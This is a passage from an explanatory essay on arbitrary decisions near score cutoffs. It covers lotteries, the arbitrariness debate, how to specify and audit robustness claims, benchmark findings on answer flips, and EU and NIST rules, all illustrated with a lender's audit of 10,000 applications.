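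They also tried drawing lots only among people on whom retrained models disagreed, the group for whom Cooper and colleagues would give no answer. For one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places by lot with a loss of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when they allocated the same number of places by lot among people near the cutoff.

The partial lottery gives a person near the old cut roughly a one in two chance of a place, instead of a certain outcome. It also replaces the single jump at the old cut with two jumps, each about half as large. Someone in the top eighth is guaranteed a place, while someone just below it has about a one in two chance, and there is a similar drop at the bottom of the draw. To remove these jumps, the chance would have to rise smoothly from zero to one across the whole range.

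Even a weighted lottery wouldn't help the loan applicant at 53. If the chance of approval rose evenly from zero at a score of 44 to certainty at 56, the lender would refuse her 27% of the time, compared with 16% under the plain cut. A lottery shares out something scarce among people with nearly equal claims, but it doesn't correct measurement errors. Where there is a right answer and enough for everyone who qualifies, it only adds mistakes. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries for criminal trials for a related reason, since a court has to judge each defendant on the facts and not in comparison with others.

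A lottery also raises the flip rate, because a second draw can turn out differently. An organization that uses one should draw each applicant's number once and record it, so that anyone can rerun the decision and get the same result.

Research funders have been using partial lotteries for some years. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, introduced one for its small grants in 2022 and has extended the trial to 2028 (British Academy, *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025). Its fellows first check whether each application is good enough, and a random draw then decides which of the roughly 60% that pass get the money. Ken Emond, its head of research awards, said in a webinar that assessors used to spend a significant amount of time at the end of the process on "very fine distinctions" between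 applications (quoted in SmartyGrants, *Grantmaking in the AI age*).

Applications rose from around 600 to over 1,100 per round. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but so did their share of applications, from 13% to 19%. Most of the change therefore seems to come from who applied, perhaps because these researchers expected a fairer hearing, rather than from how the draw treated them. There was no comparison group, so other causes are possible. *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that the Academy's head also saw greater acceptance among rejected applicants. That makes sense, since losing a draw is not a judgement on one's work. Applicants who just miss the quality threshold are still rejected on the quality of their work, and the cutoff they face is as sharp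 as before.

### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

People who lose a loan over a rounding error tend to call the decision arbitrary. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) conclude that when employers and lenders are free to choose their own criteria, a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody.

They first separate several meanings of "arbitrary". If it means unpredictable, the applicant has a complaint only in special circumstances, for example if she relied on criteria that an employer had announced, and they are unsure whether even that is enough. If it means that no rule governed the decision, the complaint hardly fits an algorithm, which always follows some rule. Most plausibly, it means that the decision made no sense, but that depends on whose interests are considered. A lender that rejects a good borrower because of a quirk in its software mainly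 fails to serve its own interest in profit, and borrowers have no general right to lenders who are good at business. If the lender also had a duty to act in the borrower's interest, the wrong would lie in breaking that duty, whether or not the decision was arbitrary.

A lottery also passes this test. Someone who loses may object that the organization should have at least some reason for denying her something important. Creel and Hellman reply that it may have a good reason for holding the lottery, namely that it considers this the fairest way to choose.

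Their conclusion doesn't mean that the flip was harmless, since the applicant may have lost a house. It also doesn't cover organizations that have to apply given criteria. If the law entitles every household below $2,000 to an allowance and the agency refuses a family on $1,850 because of a typing error, the family has a straightforward complaint.

In their view, shutting people out everywhere wrongs them. An applicant rejected because of one manager's quirks may succeed with another manager, but if all managers use the same software, its quirks exclude the same people every time. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used hiring software from one supplier, HireVue. Suppose four lenders can each accept half of a group of equally good applicants. If they share a model, all four reject the same half. If each lender draws lots separately, only one in sixteen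 applicants is rejected by all four. In Jain and colleagues' simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that gave up 2% of expected accuracy reduced the share of people rejected by everyone by more than 20%.

A lender has reason to care about its competitors' systems as well as its own, because an arbitrary cutoff that would be tolerable at one bank becomes hard to justify when every bank uses it. A review band also helps little if all the reviewers rely on the same score.

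### The case for a sharp cut

Every remedy makes the rule more complicated, and a simple cutoff has advantages. A family can compare its income with $2,000 and know before applying whether it qualifies. An official can decide in seconds, and an auditor can check the decision years later by repeating it. Reviewers cost money, cause delay, and introduce their own inconsistencies. Jain and colleagues point to research in which judges disagreed with one another about the same case, and with their own earlier decisions in similar cases. Discretion also allows favouritism, which is hard to detect when cases could reasonably go either way.

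Predictability has a drawback, because people who know the cutoff can adjust their figures to clear it. But they can do the same with the edges of a published band.

A cutoff can work well even if it could just as reasonably have been set somewhere else. A voting age of 18 is arbitrary in that sense, because nobody becomes competent to vote overnight. It still works well, because a birth certificate settles almost every case and anyone who is too young will be old enough later. The lender's cutoff is a problem mostly because the score is too imprecise for it.

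That suggests keeping the cut and setting a standard for the measurement. OIML describes such a rule for checking measuring instruments. The uncertainty of the inspector's own measurement (two standard errors) must be at most a third of the permitted error. If it is, the inspector accepts any instrument whose measured error is within the permitted limit, with no guard band. A lender could likewise use a plain cut only once its scores were precise enough. With an error of 0.5 points instead of 3, it would wrongly refuse the applicant at 53 about once in a billion applications, so a review band would barely help her.

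## Judging a claim of robustness

A lender that has improved its measurements or set up a review band may want to tell customers and regulators that its decisions are robust. Outsiders can check this claim only if it is specific enough for a test to prove it wrong. "Our model is robust to errors in the data" is too vague to test, because nobody can tell which errors it covers or how many flips would refute it.

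### What a claim has to state

The table sets out a claim that somebody else could check, for a lender that again approves applicants who score 50 or more.

| Part of the claim | The lender's choice |
|---|---|
| Outcome that must stay stable | Whether the score is below 50 or not |
| Perturbation set | Errors in stated income, with a standard deviation of $1,000 for employees and $4,000 for the self-employed |
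| Grounds for the set | The lender asked a sample of each group for their income twice |
| Worst case or probability | 20 random errors per application, counted as a flip if any of them changes the outcome |
| Tolerance | Flips in at most 0.5% of all applications |
| Test cases | A random sample of 10,000 real applications |
| Borderline cases | A loan officer decides applications that score from 48 to 52, so flips there don't count |

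The number of random errors tried is easy to leave out, but it affects the result. If each random error has a 2% chance of flipping a decision, 20 errors have a 33% chance of flipping it at least once, and 100 errors have an 87% chance. A lender that wanted a low figure could try fewer errors. Random errors are a suitable test for a claim about honest mistakes, but a claim about fraud would need certificates or a search for the worst change.

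Under the claim, any score change that crosses 50 counts as a flip, even if the new score falls in the review band. This is strict but reasonable, because an applicant who scores 47 is refused outright, although a different income figure within the margin of error might have given her 51.

The claim also has to name the version of the system. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. The evidence may no longer be valid after someone changes the model, a prompt or a connected tool, so they want the affected parts retested after each change. If the lender retrains its model in March, its January test covered only the old version.

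### Setting a tolerance

A tolerance should depend on how much harm a flip does and how many decisions the system makes. If it makes $N$ decisions a year, each flip does harm $h$ on average, and the organization can justify a total harm of at most $H$, the tolerance is

$$\alpha = \frac{H}{N h}$$

Suppose the lender makes 10,000 decisions a year. A wrong refusal costs an applicant about $2,000, because she has to take a more expensive loan elsewhere, and the lender and a consumer group agree to limit the total cost to applicants to $100,000 a year. The tolerance is then $100{,}000 / (10{,}000 \times 2{,}000)$, or 0.5%, which is 50 applications. This is cautious, because it treats every application that flips as a wrong refusal, even though one that flips under only one of 20 random errors will usually get the right decision.

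If the lender grew to a million decisions a year, the same limit on total harm would require a tolerance of 0.005%. With the tolerance kept at 0.5%, each applicant's risk would be no greater than at a small lender, but 5,000 people a year could be affected, and a lender that large can afford to do better. It seems sensible to limit both the total harm and each person's risk, and to use whichever tolerance is lower.

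An average harm can be misleading when a few flips are much worse than the rest. A thousand flips that cost $10 each do the same total harm as one that costs $10,000, but hardly anyone would consider them equivalent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that is safe 99% of the time may do catastrophic harm the other 1%. They mention that US aviation regulators aim for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the earlier sampling bound, supporting that figure through testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, so the evidence has to come largely from proofs and backup systems.

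They also argue that the requirements should be stricter when nobody checks a system's output before it takes effect. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but the same failure rate could be unacceptable in a system that issues refunds by itself.

### Stable answers to different cases

A system that always gives the same answer never flips, so a flip rate needs a second figure that shows whether the system responds to changes that matter. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) tested 40 decision models of the same kind as GPT-6 Luna Decisions. One part of its benchmark has 7,800 items in groups of closely related cases, most of which differ in a single decisive detail. In one pair, a buyer wants the price plus shipping to be less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. The total is 500.83 in one case and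 500.85 in the other, so the right answers are "yes" and "no". The difference matters here because the prices and the rule are exact, whereas one this small should not matter in an estimated income.

As with contrast consistency, a model gets credit for a group only if it answers every case in the group correctly, so a model that always answers "yes" would get no credit on such pairs.

Reordering the answer options changed only 0.3% of the answers from two Cloudflare models, Clef 27B and Clef flash, compared with 1.5% to 8.2% for the other nine models in that test. That measure alone would rank them first for robustness. But on a slightly revised set of items, Clef 27B got only 24.9% of the groups entirely right and Clef flash 12.5%, while random guessing would get 16.1%. Rewriting the cases as emails, tickets or memos also changed far more of their answers than reordering did, 13.5% for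 Clef 27B and 19.7% for Clef flash.

### Flips that cancel out

A system's accuracy can stay the same after a perturbation even if individual decisions flip, because changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right. A company that reports unchanged accuracy therefore hasn't shown that its system's decisions are stable.

For yes-or-no decisions, the two accuracy figures set limits on how many flips there can be. If $A_0$ is the accuracy before the change and $A_1$ the accuracy after it, the flip rate $F$ satisfies

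$$|A_1 - A_0| \;\le\; F \;\le\; \min(A_0 + A_1,\; 2 - A_0 - A_1)$$

If accuracy is 80% both before and after the input change, the flip rate can be anything from 0 to 40%. At most 20% of the answers can turn from wrong to right, because only 20% were wrong, and an equal number must turn from right to wrong to keep accuracy at 80%. At 95% accuracy, up to 10% of the answers can flip, and at 100%, none can. Flips hidden by stable accuracy are therefore a bigger problem on hard tasks, where accuracy is lower.

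In DecisionPivot, Zhuang and colleagues reordered the options for a model called JEV-27B, and 4.9% of its answers changed. About 1.8% of all answers turned from right to wrong and 1.9% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points. The other changes were from one wrong answer to another. No answers changed when they repeated the original test, so the flips came from the new order and not from random variation.

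Rewriting the cases in a more natural form had a larger effect. It changed 20.7% of the answers from Nimble v3, a smaller model, but the share of groups Nimble got entirely right fell by only 0.2 points. Nimble gets most groups wrong, so many of its answers can change without affecting that score. SL-27B Instant gets about three quarters of the groups right, but 5.8% of its answers still changed while its score rose by 0.2 points. The company StartLux produced both the benchmark and this model, so the model's ranking deserves some caution, but that hardly affects the finding that answers can change while the score barely does.

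### Robustness as a ratio of accuracies

The same problem affects a prominent study of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 research and office tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

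Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. To test robustness, the researchers then made three kinds of changes. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. A program made some of the agents' tool calls fail. Another program changed the format of data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved only slightly. Most agents handled failed calls and new formats well, but rewording affected some much more than others, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline request allows only a few sensible actions however the customer words it, whereas rewording a research question can lead an agent to a different search.

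The good results for failed calls are weaker evidence than they seem. The program triggered a failure on 20% of calls, but according to the published outline of its code, it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent therefore received an error on only $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or about 2%, of calls. A claim about robustness to failures should state how often failures reach the system.

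All three robustness scores use the same formula:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{accuracy before the change}},\; 1\right)$$

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks. After a rewording, it fails 15 of those and completes 15 others, so $R = 60/60 = 1$ even though 30 outcomes have changed. If it instead fails 10 and completes 20 others, the ratio is $70/60$, which the formula caps at 1. A score below 1 suggests that the change did harm, but a score of 1 doesn't show that outcomes were stable. Stability matters to an airline's customers, for example, because the same refund request could succeed in one wording and fail in another.

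The study measures stability task by task for identical runs. If an agent completes a task in a share $p$ of its runs, the task scores $(2p-1)^2$. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and only 0.04 if it succeeds in three runs out of five. All the models scored rather low on this measure, so some of the changes after a rewording would probably have happened without it. The researchers could also compare results before and after rewording task by task, subtract the noise floor, and report the remainder alongside $R$.

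### What law and standards require

The main legal and technical documents let the company that provides the system, or its customers, choose the perturbation set and the tolerance. The central EU provision, Article 15 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*), requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples.

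Providers must declare their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Article 15 has no matching rule for robustness, so a lender's supplier could declare an accuracy of 95% without publishing a flip rate. The article does require the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness.

These rules don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. The rules for AI in products such as machinery start on August 2, 2028. The EU postponed these dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

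Those standards matter because the law presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. According to the European Parliament, the others were still in development then, so there was no harmonised standard for robustness.

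The plans for a standard have also changed. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists a 2026 draft called "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu, an EU project that supports standards experts, lists accuracy as a separate part on its own *AI trustworthiness framework* page. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on November 27 the ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more transparent about how AI standards are developed. If a committee decides how many flips are acceptable, people outside it should be able to see its reasons.

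The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview of assessment methods. Part 2, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* page, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. A formal method needs a specific property to prove, such as "no change of up to $2,000 in income flips this decision", and the user has to choose the amount.

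In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and lets each organization set its own risk tolerance. It describes robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, so a system could fit the description even if some of its decisions flipped, as long as the flips cancelled out. Pan and colleagues also describe a 2026 NIST draft called TEVV-Athlon, which sets out four stages of evaluation: stating the objectives, designing tests for the setting, taking the measurements and questioning the evidence. An organization could follow these stages to produce a claim like the lender's, but they set no limit that the claim has to meet.

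Leaving the numbers open makes sense because no single tolerance would suit both a lender and an aircraft. But a provider that sets its own tolerance can measure its flip rate first and then choose a tolerance just above it. A standard could prevent some of this without fixing a number for everybody, by requiring the perturbation set to cover the measured error in each input and requiring providers to publish the flip rate next to the accuracy. The OIML rule for checking measuring instruments similarly ties the inspector's uncertainty to the permitted error.

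### An audit of 10,000 applications

Suppose an auditor tests the lender's claim by rescoring each of the 10,000 applications 20 times, with a random income error each time. The decision flips at least once for 400 applications.

| Original score | Applications | Flip at least once |
|---|---|---|
| In the review band, 48 to 52 | 1,000 | 340 |
| Outside the band, employees | 8,100 | 16 |
| Outside the band, self-employed | 900 | 44 |

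The 60 flips outside the band are 0.6% of all applications, which is more than the tolerance of 0.5%, so the claim fails.

The lender might reply that this was bad luck. If the applications are a random sample, the true rate could be from about 0.46% to 0.77%, so it may be within the tolerance, but the lender has to show that it is. The test would have supported the claim with 95% confidence only if the auditor had found 38 flips or fewer. The lender can fairly ask for a larger test, provided that it also publishes the result of the first one.

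The lender could also ask to raise the tolerance to 0.6%. This would be hard to defend if the only reason were the failed audit, since the old limit came from an agreement about harm. New evidence about harm would be a better reason. If a wrong refusal turned out to cost $1,500 instead of $2,000, the formula would give a tolerance of 0.67%, and the measured rate would be within it. The consumer group should check the $1,500 figure, because the lender now has an interest in a low estimate.

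A third possibility is to count flips differently. If each of the 60 applications flips under 3 of the 20 errors on average, a single random error flips 0.09% of applications. That legitimately measures how often an error changes a decision, but the lender can't compare it with a tolerance it set for applications that flip under any of 20 errors.

In the table, only 0.2% of employees' applications flip outside the band, compared with 4.9% for the self-employed, whose stated incomes are less accurate. The lender could respond more usefully by restricting its claim to employees, for whom it would be true. That would be honest if the lender stated the restriction clearly, but it would do nothing for the self-employed, who are the most likely to get an arbitrary decision.

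Widening the review band to 47–53 for everyone would add about 500 reviews. If it covered 25 of the 60 flips, the rate would fall to 0.35%. Widening it to 45–55 for the self-employed alone would add only about 150 reviews, and if it covered 36 of their 44 flips, the rate would fall to 0.24%. But more self-employed applicants would have to wait for a decision.

Better still, the lender could ask self-employed applicants for their tax returns. If this made their income figures as accurate as employees', and their flip rate fell to the same 0.2%, only about 18 applications outside the band would flip in total. Asking for tax returns would also help self-employed applicants inside the band, which widening the band would not.

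The lender should still examine the 340 flips that its claim leaves out. It could reduce the flip rate outside the band to zero by widening the band to cover every score, so it has to report how many applications go to review. It should also have two loan officers decide some of those applications separately. If the officers disagreed on 20% of the 340, 68 applicants' results would depend on which officer read the file, compared with the 60 applicants whose flips made the claim fail.

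Whichever remedy the lender chooses, it needs to repeat the audit on new applications. The lender would have chosen the new band to cover the flips in these 10,000 applications, so the band will probably look better on them than on the next 10,000. Zhuang and colleagues likewise say that confidence thresholds need checking on separate cases before anyone relies on them.
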